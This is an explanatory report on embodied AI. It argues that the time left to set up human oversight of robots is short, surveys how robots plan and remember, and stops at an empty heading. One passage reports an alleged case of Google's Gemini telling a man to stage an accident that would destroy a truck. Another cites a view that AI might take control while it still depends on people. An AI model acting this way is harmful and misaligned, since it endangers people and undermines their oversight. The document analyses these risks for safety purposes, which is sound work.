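# AI planning in the physical world and the time left for human oversight

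## The claim and the argument behind it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world, acts on it through a machine, and then senses the result. Many people in the industry call it physical AI. Self-driving cars, drones, warehouse robots and humanoid robots all count if their software has some freedom to decide what to do. In 2026, several AI developers said that such systems would plan and carry out long tasks while remembering what they had seen and done. Meanwhile, a small group of safety researchers argued that people will find these machines much harder to oversee than chatbots. Together, the two claims lead to the conclusion that little time remains to establish human oversight of AI in the physical world.

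They are separate claims, though, made mostly by different people, and few people assert both in full.

### Basic terms

Neither robots nor research on robot safety is new. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe their subject as the overlap of two existing technologies. An industrial robot arm has a body but little capacity to reason, while an AI agent that manages someone's email can reason but has no body. They concede that the name "embodied AI" is partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. Definitions also differ on borderline cases. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who started a laboratory for physical AI safety in 2026, require at least one actuator (a part, such as a motor, that moves something) and a degree of autonomy. They exclude AI that gets physical work done by instructing people.

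The recent change is in the software. For decades engineers built a separate controller for each skill, such as stitching a wound or climbing stairs. Developers can now train one large model, called a robot foundation model, on broad data and then adapt it to many robots and tasks. The model takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "tidy the kitchen", and images from the robot's cameras, and produces movement commands.

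Human oversight means people's ability to understand, test, correct, stop and replace an AI system. Being able to stop the system is only part of this. For example, a city might be able to halt a faulty fleet of delivery robots but not replace it, because the city no longer has any other way to move parcels.

### Who claims what

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has given the fullest account of what developers are aiming for. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company now called AMI Labs. Scientific American reported in *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that he wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, reason, plan complex sequences of actions, and have persistent memory, which keeps information from one task or day to the next for use in later decisions. In slides from April 2026,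 LeCun (2026) divided the memory into four kinds (factual, working, episodic and procedural) and said that the planning should be hierarchical, with large goals broken into smaller ones. The technical basis is a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action.

Part of LeCun's case is about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that each of the child's two million optic nerve fibres carries roughly one byte a second. That comes to about 110 trillion bytes of visual data, which he says is more than a language model sees in training. He concludes that AI has to learn from cameras and other sensors as well as from text.

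All of this describes a goal that LeCun does not say anyone has reached. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can do without training. He spoke of a "huge gap" between systems that understand language and those that understand the real world, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He also does not say that oversight will suffer, and AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among its four aims, along with memory and planning.

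Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was bolder about timing. "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here," he said in a press release from Nvidia (2026) on 5 January. In a second statement that day, he applied the phrase to physical AI in general and named robotaxis among the first to benefit, as Axios reported in *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). The phrase refers to late 2022, when ChatGPT suddenly increased the use of language models and public attention to them. Huang worded the remark as a fact, but TechTarget's *Smarter robots* later reported it as a prediction. The legal notice under Nvidia's press release supports that reading, since it lists the arrival of the "ChatGPT moment" among the forward-looking statements, the category for expectations that may prove wrong. Nvidia also sells chips and software to robot makers, so the remark was partly advertising.

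The startup Physical Intelligence made a smaller and more concrete claim in March 2026, when it announced a memory system that lets its robot models carry out complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

The people who worry about oversight are fewer, and their organisations are newer. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking had published a method for interpreting and steering robot foundation models from the inside. In mid-2026 they launched a nonprofit, the Physical AI Safety Institute, with a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Its founding paper, *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, calls the subject a blind spot in AI safety research. In a call for papers for the institute's first workshop, planned for November in Austin, Haon (2026) wrote that almost nobody was working on the safety of robot foundation models. Alt and colleagues followed with Convergent Robotics, which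 intends to attack leading robot models on real hardware to find out how they fail. Academic work was already under way. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argued that because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, the robots need several layers of safeguards that take account of context.

These writers are careful about capability. The Physical AI Safety Institute acknowledges that today's best AI systems could more easily get a person to do a physical task than control a robot to do it. It expects this to change in the near future, and asks readers to take seriously that investors' bet on general-purpose robots "may be correct". *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, an online essay from 2026, explicitly states that a humanoid robot will not end the world. A single failure usually causes one injury or one crash, although a fleet of robots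 running the same model can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Combining Huang's statements about the speed of progress with the safety groups' warnings about its dangers therefore produces an argument that neither side has made in full.

### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, it runs as follows.

1. AI will soon carry out long physical tasks, using a memory of what it has seen and done.
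2. People will have less time to stop a harmful action.
3. Testing a system, rehearsing its actions and undoing its mistakes will be less dependable.
4. AI will stop needing human labour, which now limits it.
5. Safeguards will take longer to build than the capability takes to arrive.

Conclusion: the time for establishing human oversight is short.

Hardly anyone disputes that embodied AI is moving toward long tasks that require memory. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) treats planning and both short-term and long-term memory as things an embodied agent needs, and companies are building them. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, researchers at Penn's GRASP Lab consider it settled that foundation models can control robots. For them, the open question is whether engineers can make that reliably safe. The dispute is over whether robots will handle long tasks soon, since ten minutes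 of household work is real progress but still far short of a working day.

People have less time to stop a harmful action when an AI acts in the physical world. A company can hold an AI agent's email in a queue until someone has read it, but it can't pause a falling load, a moving vehicle or an approaching toddler, which are the examples *Open Questions* gives. Stopping the machine may not help either, since a drone that simply halts drops out of the sky, and a robot that freezes may be holding something hot.

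How much this premise proves depends on what the robot is compared with. A robot plainly leaves less time for oversight than a software agent does, but it may leave no less than an older factory robot, which also moves too fast for a supervisor to catch every error. Factories dealt with this problem by keeping people away from the machines, and the added danger of the new robots comes largely from removing that separation. Alt and colleagues note that most robot work involving contact still requires a safety fence or similar equipment, which rules out the close cooperation with people that the new models are meant to allow.

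**Testing, rehearsal and undoing are less dependable in the physical world.** Software developers can try out an agent in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no damage), read an exact log of what it did, and restore the earlier state. *Open Questions* argues that the physical counterparts of these tools are only approximate. A simulated kitchen never quite matches the real one, a robot's log records its software's estimate of what was in the room, which may be wrong, and no command can reverse an injury such as a broken wrist.

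*The world model and spatial intelligence era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reaches a compatible finding from a different starting point: no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model intended for safety-critical use. The essay's premise is still modest, because it allows that an estimate can be good enough to act on. The essay also acknowledges that its position would be undercut if safety results from a simulator reliably held on real hardware, since evaluating robots would then become an ordinary benchmarking problem.

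**An end to the need for human labour.** An AI system pursuing something harmful in the physical world generally has to find a person to do it, and people refuse, lose interest or leave. The Physical AI Safety Institute illustrates this with a case now in litigation. Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck. He gave up waiting for the truck and left. The institute argues that if a robot had been in his place, the need for a human helper would not have prevented the harm. A robot would also have needed the truck to turn up, which weakens the example, but the general point about reluctant human helpers does not depend on it.

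In its strongest form, the premise describes what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Oversight could weaken long before then. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems might plausibly take control while they still depended on people for key physical tasks, and that work on safeguards should not wait for self-sufficiency.

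**Safeguards that arrive late.** This premise holds that safeguards are developing more slowly than the technology, and its supporters offer more evidence about the pace of safeguards than about the pace of the technology. Perlo and colleagues consider existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient, and warn that better software could leave less time to act. The European Union's AI Act treats most advanced physical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of it, but Alt and colleagues say there are no good technical means of meeting that requirement. Russell Wald, who directs the Stanford institute, recalls warning the US Congress about language models before ChatGPT appeared and being ignored. He thinks the same thing is happening again and says many lawmakers don't know what a world model is, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers warn US politics is repeating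 its ChatGPT mistake with world models*.

The Physical AI Safety Institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build robot foundation models and general-purpose humanoids, and says that, to its knowledge, dedicated safety funding rounds to zero. This comparison probably overstates the imbalance because it leaves out what robot makers spend on safety from their own budgets.

The institute accepts that customers will force companies to fix visible failures. Robot foundation models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of attempts in controlled tests, and no household will put up with a machine that fails so often, so developers will have to fix that before they can sell anything. The institute is concerned about robots that do very well in tests and then cause harm in circumstances that nobody tried. Alt and colleagues trust the market less, even for ordinary accidents, and point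 to the British factories of the 1830s, where many workers lost fingers and hands before regulation caught up. Perlo and colleagues allow that human-level AI could speed up the spread of robots but also make stronger safety measures possible.

The conclusion depends on some of the five premises more than others. The claims that capability will arrive soon and safeguards late are the reason to think time is short. If capable robots are thirty years away, there is plenty of time to establish oversight, however fast the robots can move. The claims about stopping, testing and undoing explain why there is so much to build. If a method of oversight that worked for chatbots also worked for robots, there would be far less to do. The claim about human labour mainly affects how bad a failure could get, so someone who rejects it can still accept the rest of the argument.

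### Two meanings of "window"

People who say that the window for human oversight is closing may have either of two lengths of time in mind.

*Time to intervene* is the time between the first sign that a particular action is going wrong and the moment harm can no longer be prevented. For example, a cook who sees milk rising in the pan has a few seconds before it boils over. *Time to prepare* is the number of years left to build oversight before capable physical systems are in wide use. Similarly, parents of a newborn have some months to fit a stair gate before the child can crawl.

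The time a person has to react to a robot can shrink while the time regulators have to prepare stays the same or grows, and vice versa. Lee describes Starship's pavement delivery robot as a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour. If a city that had expected a few dozen of these robots by 2035 let in ten thousand next spring, pedestrians would still have as long to step out of the way of any one robot, but the city's inspectors would lose most of a decade of preparation. If the maker of a humanoid robot doubled the speed of its arms and then postponed its launch by five years, a person standing beside it would have about half as long to react to a bad movement, while regulators would have five more years to prepare.

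The same distinction applies to remedies and evidence. A speed limit on robots gives people more time to intervene but does not delay the robots' spread, while a slow licensing process does the reverse. Human reaction times cannot show that capable robots are coming soon, and sales forecasts cannot show whether anyone would reach the stop button in time.

The time to intervene and the time to prepare are linked in one way. *Open Questions* argues that when an accident unfolds faster than a person can respond, control has to be automatic, and that engineers have to install and certify it before the robot starts operating. A shorter time to intervene therefore adds to the work people must finish during the time to prepare.

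## How a machine plans physical action

Clearing a table after dinner takes a person a few minutes and little thought, but a robot needs long-horizon planning to do it. This means choosing a sequence of many dependent steps towards a distant goal and revising those steps as things change. The robot has to take the cutlery off the plates before stacking them, and if a glass tips over, it has to deal with the spill before going on.

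Developers have three main ways to build a system that plans physical action. One is to have the system use a world model to predict the results of many possible movements and pick the best. Another is to train a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The third is to have a general-purpose AI agent split the job into steps and call on other software to move the robot. Many recent systems combine these designs, each of which has its own weaknesses.

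### Planning with a world model

A photograph of a dinner table contains a lot that a robot doesn't need, such as the grain of the wood. The planner therefore starts by passing the image through an encoder, a neural network that converts it into a list of numbers called a latent state, or z. The numbers summarise the scene in a form that people cannot read directly. The world model is a function, f, that takes the latent state at time t and a possible action, a, and predicts the next latent state:

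z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t))

By feeding each prediction back into f along with another action, the planner can look several steps ahead. It also needs a goal, usually a photograph of the finished scene (here, an empty table), which the encoder converts into a latent state too. The planner then repeats this loop:

1. Encode the current camera image as z(t).
2. Propose many sequences of H actions, where H is the number of steps to look ahead, and predict the latent state each sequence leads to.
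3. Choose the sequence whose predicted end, z(t+H), is closest to the goal.
4. Carry out only the first action in that sequence.
5. Take a new image and plan again.

Replanning after every action lets the robot recover from some of its own mistakes. If a cup slips out of the gripper, the next image shows the cup where it landed, and the next plan starts from there.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used this loop to control real robot arms. The researchers trained the system in two stages. In the first, the encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video with parts of the picture hidden. It had to predict the latent description of the hidden parts rather than their exact pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

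In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a smaller network to predict the effects of actions, using less than 62 hours of video of a tabletop arm operated by remote control. The clips lasted four seconds and had no labels for what the operator was trying to do or whether it had worked. The encoder turned each frame into a latent state of about 360,000 numbers, while each action was seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its angle and one for how far it was open. The most striking part of the result is how little robot data the training used, which fits LeCun's argument that AI can learn much of what it needs by watching.

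To choose an action, the system sampled 800 candidates at random, predicted the outcome of each, and sampled the next batch around the best ones. After ten rounds, it used the average of the best candidates. One movement of at most 13 centimetres therefore took about 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds on a single graphics card. The same search with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts video instead of latent states, took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates.

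The team tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. For comparison, they ran Octo, an older model that outputs movements without searching.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
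| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The individual figures are rough. For instance, the robot succeeded more often at placing a box than at grasping one, although placing a box requires grasping it. But V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo on every task that involved an object.

People still did much of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The system used four actions for the first, ten for the second and four for the third. In the timed tests, it planned only one action ahead. At 16 seconds each, 18 actions take nearly five minutes, so moving twenty objects would take more than an hour and a half, and someone would have to photograph every stage in advance.

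Assran and colleagues give two reasons why looking further ahead is hard. Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with the number of moves. With only ten possible movements at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten moves. Yet a planner that doesn't look ahead can get stuck immediately. If its goal is to make the scene look like an empty table, reaching for the cup on the table brings it no closer, because the cup hasn't moved and an arm is now in view.

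Researchers have since worked on both problems. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a much larger world model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on nearly 6,700 hours of action from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a photograph of the final scene, the model used a real arm to grasp an object in 67% of attempts, lift one in 50%, and pick one up and place it in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but V-JEPA 2 was also given intermediate photographs. Planning several steps took a few seconds, with the arm connected to a cluster of graphics processors.

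Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. In simulation, abilities appeared in a regular order as training compute increased: moving the arm, carrying an object, getting round an obstacle, and finally pushing an object to a target, which took roughly a hundred times as much compute as simple arm movements. This order makes progress somewhat predictable, but Zholus and colleagues found that their models were close to the limit of what they could learn from the existing robot data.

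LeCun and researchers at AMI Labs and several universities have tried to shorten the search by planning at several timescales. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each level takes steps twice as long as the level below and has its own, coarser latent state. The top level makes a rough plan for reaching the goal. The first predicted state in that plan becomes the goal for the next level down, and the lowest level produces the movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot with a single level of planning succeeded 18% of the time, while three levels raised this to 73% and used less computing. The upper levels represented the robot's location but not the position of its legs.

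It is less clear how much this would help with a table. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%. In the simulated object-handling tasks, the upper levels discarded little detail, apparently because everything in the scene changed at similar speeds. The team also used video of real robots, but only to compare the system's plans with recorded movements. *H-JEPA* is therefore a step towards the hierarchical planning that LeCun has called for, but does not yet demonstrate it on a working robot.

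Hierarchy also brings a new kind of error. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out that a wrong subgoal at the top misdirects every level below it. The paper's own contribution is faster planning. A trained network proposes complete action sequences, and the world model only has to pick the best of 32.

### Going directly from images to movement

A vision-language-action model generates movements directly from images and instructions, without a search. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions about pictures, add a part that outputs movements, and train the whole on demonstrations, many of them by people operating a robot remotely. Given the words "clear the table" and a view of the plates, the model produces a short burst of movement, then uses an updated view to produce the next. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) combined a slower part, which interpreted the scene and the instruction,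 with a faster part that generated movements in real time.

This design works well when the scene resembles the demonstrations. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* says it does worse when the shapes, positions or lighting change, because the underlying model has learned to describe the world but not to predict it. The model can identify a mug without having learned what happens when the gripper closes on it.

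Nvidia uses a world action model, which is a video-prediction model that learns to output movements along with the expected camera view. The company presented its latest, GR00T 2, in November 2026 and said it would release the model in December. GR00T 2 takes recent camera frames, an instruction and the state of the robot's body, and generates the next few seconds of images together with the movements that should produce those images. Small modules then translate the movements into commands for a particular robot's motors, as *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) explains.

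Because the model learns how scenes change, it can learn from people as well as robots. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that the model's training data included more than 400,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people at work, compared with 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. A developer who wants a robot to stack plates can therefore film people stacking plates, which is much cheaper than steering a robot through the job hundreds of times.

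A smaller version of GR00T 2 that runs on a humanoid robot's own computer takes 124 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2. But while V-JEPA 2 predicts the outcomes of thousands of candidate actions and rejects nearly all of them, GR00T 2 generates one movement and its expected outcome together, then carries out the movement. If the predicted video showed a plate sliding off the table, nothing in that process would stop the robot unless developers had added a separate check.

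How much the video model itself contributes is still uncertain. Nvidia compared two robot controllers with the same training recipe. The one that started from a model trained on many kinds of action data succeeded in 36.8% of simulated tasks, against 28.1% for the other. Both controllers had the same architecture, so the result is better evidence for the value of broad training data than for the architecture, which Nvidia says it clearly supports. In a separate test of GR00T 2, adding the human video raised success on a real robot from 50% to 70%, which is also evidence for broad training data. Neither experiment compares a world action model with a vision-language-action model trained on equivalent data.

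### Handing the job to an agent

The systems described so far mostly plan a few seconds of movement at a time. To clear a whole table, developers often add an AI agent that keeps track of the job. Google DeepMind (2025) used two models. One planned the task, gave the other a plain-language instruction for each step, and estimated how well the task was going. The other turned the instructions into movements. On our table, the planning model might start with "pick up the nearest glass", check the camera to see whether the glass has gone, and choose the next instruction. It could also search the web, for example to find out which takeaway boxes are recyclable.

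The successor to the planning model came out in July 2026, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it can plan tasks that last several minutes. Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model can pass its instructions to any vision-language-action model. A robot maker can therefore improve the planning without replacing the part that controls the arms.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the range of freedom that agents have. SayCan, a 2022 system, is at one extreme because it picks one skill at a time from a fixed menu. It scores how well each skill fits the instruction and multiplies that score by an estimate of how likely the skill is to work at that moment. Suppose "fetch a sponge" scores 0.6 for fit but only 0.1 for feasibility because the sponge is in a closed cupboard, which gives a product of 0.06. If "pick up the cup" scores 0.4 and 0.8, its product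 is 0.32, so the robot picks up the cup.

At the other extreme, the agent writes a program. In a system called Code as Policies, a language model writes Python code that calls functions for finding objects, working out positions and moving the arm. For our table, the code might tell the robot to find the nearest cup, try to grasp it, check whether the gripper is holding anything, try again if not, and repeat until no cups are left. If a routine is faulty, an engineer can find and correct it. The robot can also reuse the program, which is a simple form of memory.

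By 2026, agents could write some of the robot's basic skills as well. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable that wrote a controller for pushing a T-shaped block into position, without seeing any demonstrations. In an Nvidia project, three coding agents wrote control code, tested it on real robot arms, studied the failures and revised the code. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reported that the robots sorted tiny pins, cut zip ties and fitted graphics cards into computers with a 99% success rate.

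The robots reached that 99% with up to eight attempts allowed at each part of a task. A robot with an independent 44% chance of success on each attempt would do equally well over eight attempts. In the Nvidia project the attempts were not independent, because each retry drew on the previous failure, but the 99% still measures eventual success and not how often the robots succeeded the first time. Eventual success may be good enough for pins in a box, but a robot clearing wine glasses may not get a second attempt.

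An agent also adds delay. When an agent supervised GR00T 2 in a rubbish-sorting task, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, according to Infobae. The agent's checks are also limited by what it can detect. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that many systems check a result by having a model inspect an image. If the model failed to detect a clear glass earlier, it may well miss the glass again during the check.

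### Why long tasks are hard

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing it is p^n. With 99% success per step, a robot finishes ten steps 90% of the time but a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

If the robot notices and repairs nine slips in ten, a step fails for good only 0.1% of the time, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises to about 90%.

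| Success per step | 10 steps, no repairs | 100 steps, no repairs | 100 steps, nine slips in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 99% |

Robot foundation models typically succeed 80% to 90% of the time in controlled tests, but the table shows why those rates are a poor guide to how well a robot would tidy for a whole evening. A robot with a 90% chance of success at each skill would complete ten in a row only about a third of the time.

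Repairing slips matters as much as avoiding them in this calculation. If p is the chance that the robot completes a step without a slip, and r is the share of slips it repairs, each step fails for good with probability (1 − p) × (1 − r). Repairing nine in ten slips therefore has the same effect as making slips ten times rarer. Better prediction mainly raises p, while better checking and retrying raise r, so a developer can work on whichever is easier.

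Tests of Nvidia's GR00T 2 offer some evidence that supervision by an AI agent can make a robot model much more reliable. Docca (2026) says in *Practice Makes Precise* that AI agents can run the model's skills in sequence and recover from errors. In Nvidia's toy-assembly tests, the model completed 71% to 84% of attempts alone and 97% to 98% with an agent supervising it, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. The agent therefore prevented at least four-fifths of the failures. Error recovery doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the agent also divided the work into stages and decided what to do next.

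Real steps are not independent. When failures share a cause, the simple calculation can underestimate how often a robot finishes a long task and overestimate how much retrying helps. Suppose a robot works perfectly in 99 dining rooms but fails at everything in the hundredth because of the lighting. Its average success rate per step is 99%, and it clears 99% of tables, not the 37% the calculation predicts. Retrying doesn't help in the hundredth room, because the same lighting makes the next attempt fail too.

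Steps also differ in difficulty. If 99 of them each succeed 99.9% of the time and the last succeeds half the time, the robot finishes less than half the time, and improving the 99 easy steps will hardly change that. A slip can also make later steps harder. For example, a badly stacked plate makes the whole pile less stable.

Finally, the formula leaves out the time repairs take and the damage they may do. Some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be repaired, and others go unnoticed. Infobae, citing the researchers, reported that GR00T 2 has no sense of touch and sometimes misses a screw that is only half turned. A robot that misses a loose screw will keep building on top of it.

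### Planning and dexterity

A robot may be unable to carry out a correct plan. An agent may work out that it should move the wine glasses before the plates, but its gripper may then snap a stem. Dexterity is the physical skill of making contact with objects and moving them with the right position, timing and force. Many of V-JEPA 2's failures were failures of dexterity, in which the fingers missed the rim of the cup or did not open wide enough to fit round the box.

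*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes the accuracy of a robot's basic skills as a limit on agents that write code. An agent that can only combine and repeat those skills cannot make the robot's grip more precise than they allow. *SimEX* (2026) similarly notes that robot code from language models often depends on functions for seeing, moving and gripping that people carefully designed beforehand. One way around this is to give the agent lower-level control. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) notes that this allows more kinds of movement, but is less convenient than using ready-made skills and leaves the agent with more to work out.

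Google DeepMind's latest robots show the same gap between planning and physical skill. The planning model can organise several minutes of work, but in published results the robots are still weak at using five-fingered hands and reaching things near the floor, according to Labellerr's company blog post *Gemini Robotics 2*.

A model can also fail to follow an instruction even when the robot can make the required movement. Zholus and colleagues tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on their robot arm. It picked up and placed an object in 53% of attempts but never succeeded when told to lift one. The arm could evidently make the movement, since it had to pick up an object before placing it elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in the training data for the model to connect it with the right action.

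Better language models can therefore improve a robot's plans without making its hands any more skilful. But planning and physical skill are becoming harder to separate, because a capable agent can now use its planning ability to develop new physical skills. In the Nvidia project with the pins and graphics cards, one agent needed nearly five hours of trial and error to master a task, and a team of eight needed about two hours. That is quick compared with months of engineering, but the robots still had to make the attempts on real hardware, with objects that people were willing to risk breaking.

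## What persistent memory adds

A robot that clears the same family's table every evening could learn where the plates go and which cupboard door sticks. It would need memory, a word researchers use for three different things: the recent observations a model can take into account, a stored record it can search, and lasting changes to its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds).

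A robot can tell from recent observations what it has already done. A pot of soup looks the same before and after someone salts it, so a robot that sees only the current image cannot tell whether to add salt. Similarly, a warehouse robot cannot tell from the current image whether a closed box contains the invoice.

Persistent memory gives a robot a record of what happened before its current task. The record may include maps, past instructions and events, and where the robot last saw each object. With it, a household robot can fetch a pair of glasses from the room where it saw them yesterday instead of searching the house, and a warehouse robot can avoid an aisle it found blocked that morning.

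Changing the weights can improve the skill itself. For example, a robot might get better at opening the sticking door, which takes a feel for force and timing that is hard to write down as a fact. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls this continual learning.

Recent observations usually disappear when the task ends, so only the record and the weight changes are persistent.

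### RoboTTT and the last few minutes

Most robot foundation models choose each movement from the current camera image or a few recent ones. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar et al., 2026) extended this history about a thousandfold, to about 8,000 time steps, or roughly four and a half minutes. The Nvidia-led work was one of six finalists for the best paper awards at November's Conference on Robot Learning, according to Docca.

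The obvious way to give a robot a longer history is to keep every image and consult them all, but then each decision takes longer than the last. RoboTTT instead compresses the history into small neural networks inside the robot's model. Their weights, called fast weights, keep changing while the robot works, and the rest of the model stays fixed. At each time step t, the model turns what the robot senses and does into three lists of numbers: a key K, a value V and a query Q. Each small network, f, then goes through two steps:

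W(t) = W(t−1) − η∇‖f(K(t)) − V(t)‖²

O(t) = f(Q(t)), using the new weights W(t)

The first step stores information by adjusting the weights W so that the key comes closer to producing the value, with η setting the size of the adjustment. The second step uses the query to retrieve relevant information, and the result, O, helps the model choose the next movement. The networks never grow, so the 8,000th decision takes no longer than the first.

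The team tested the system on three assembly tasks using a two-armed robot. They compared it with GR00T N1.7, the Nvidia model it was built on, and with GDN, another way of compressing history. The table shows how often each completed the whole task.

| System | Toy car (2 minutes) | Circuit (1 minute) | Gear robot (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| GR00T N1.7, current image only | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
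| GR00T N1.7, one earlier image added | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GDN | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

RoboTTT completed the ten-stage assembly of the gear robot in only two of ten attempts, but nothing else completed it at all. With partial credit, RoboTTT averaged 79% across the tasks and GR00T N1.7 averaged 42%. Training on longer histories also helped. In an earlier round of tests, the average score rose from 44% with 1,000 time steps to 72% with 8,000, with no sign of levelling off. More history does not always help, though. Adding one earlier image to GR00T N1.7 made it worse at building the toy car.

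Memory also let the robot learn from a single example. After watching a video of a person assembling a circuit in an arrangement that was new to it, the robot reproduced the circuit in six of ten attempts with RoboTTT and in none with GDN. When someone removed a part the robot had already fitted to the toy car, the robot put it back in 33 of 40 trials with RoboTTT, 31 with GDN and 21 with GR00T N1.7. The similar results for RoboTTT and GDN show that this kind of recovery does not depend much on Nvidia's particular method.

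RoboTTT changes some of its weights, called fast weights, as it works, but it has no persistent memory. Every run starts from the same fast weights, so the robot carries nothing over from one toy car to the next.

### Records of a household

A robot needs a stored record to use what it saw days earlier. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory, describes several new tests of such records.

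*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated several days of household life and then questioned memory systems about them. In one case, a resident called Bob routinely had coffee at 08:30 on weekends. One night he set the timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrected it to 07:00. When asked what the mistaken time was, a memory package called Mem0 answered 08:30, confusing the routine with the mistake.

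The researchers' own system, ObsMem, keeps separate records of events, the current state of the house and the reliability of each fact. If Bob mentions that the laptop is on the sofa, ObsMem records this as something Bob said and gives it less weight than something the robot saw. If Bob later enters the room while the robot is elsewhere, ObsMem can mark the laptop's location as uncertain. It answered 69% of 310 questions perfectly, against 53% for the best existing systems. On 21 planning tasks it scored 0.68 out of 1, against 0.54. It did badly on facts that stayed hidden until the robot observed them, scoring 0.28, though on only six questions.

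*eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) tests for false memories. It adapts eight experiments from human psychology to tours of 20 simulated houses. In the best known experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later remember "sleep", which was not on the list. A robot that has seen a sink, a fridge and a kettle might similarly report a microwave that was never there.

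| What the test measures | Example | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting false memories | Was there a microwave in this kitchen? | 87 |
| Telling similar places apart | Which of two houses had the wine bottle? | 72 |
| Completing a partial description | Which mug does "the mug" mean? | 80 |
| Knowing the source | Did the scene description or the object detector report the bread? | 79 |
| Using the current location | Is there a chair here? | 64 |
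| Resisting interference | What was in the first house, after a tour of the second? | 69 |
| Remembering order | Did the object appear early or late in the tours? | 69 |
| Remembering over time | Was this object there, up to a simulated year ago? | 89 |

The design of the record made a large difference. In a smaller comparison, the same language model scored 84 on false memories with the full eMEM system and 58 when it could only search for similar text and filter by time. Even the full system reported objects that were absent about 15% of the time in the last test, often because it confused similar things, such as "keys" and "key chain". This rate did not rise over the simulated year.

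Old memories can also impair performance. Ding and colleagues describe a test by Soumil Rathi in which robot models with memory did worse as unrelated earlier sessions accumulated in their history.

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) required models to act on what they remembered. In one task, a book moves from the bed to a box and then to a desk, and the model has to fetch it. In another, the model has already found that a drawer is locked and should try a different one. The best of 16 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 64% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the score is probably out of date.

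The way the models failed may prove more lasting. Liang and colleagues examined 400 failures by a smaller OpenAI model and found that 61% began when the model acted on a memory that its history contradicted. Giving it as many old images as would fit lowered its success rate from 37% to 26%. As with the toy car, the model had more information but used it less well.

All these household tests took place in simulation, and two of the best-performing memory systems came from the researchers who designed the tests. *MEMORA* (2026) gets somewhat closer to real homes. It builds an editable record from first-person video of people, and a humanoid robot has used that record to plan. But the robot demonstration was not scored, and the video does not cover gradual changes over months.

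### When a robot no longer matches the one tested

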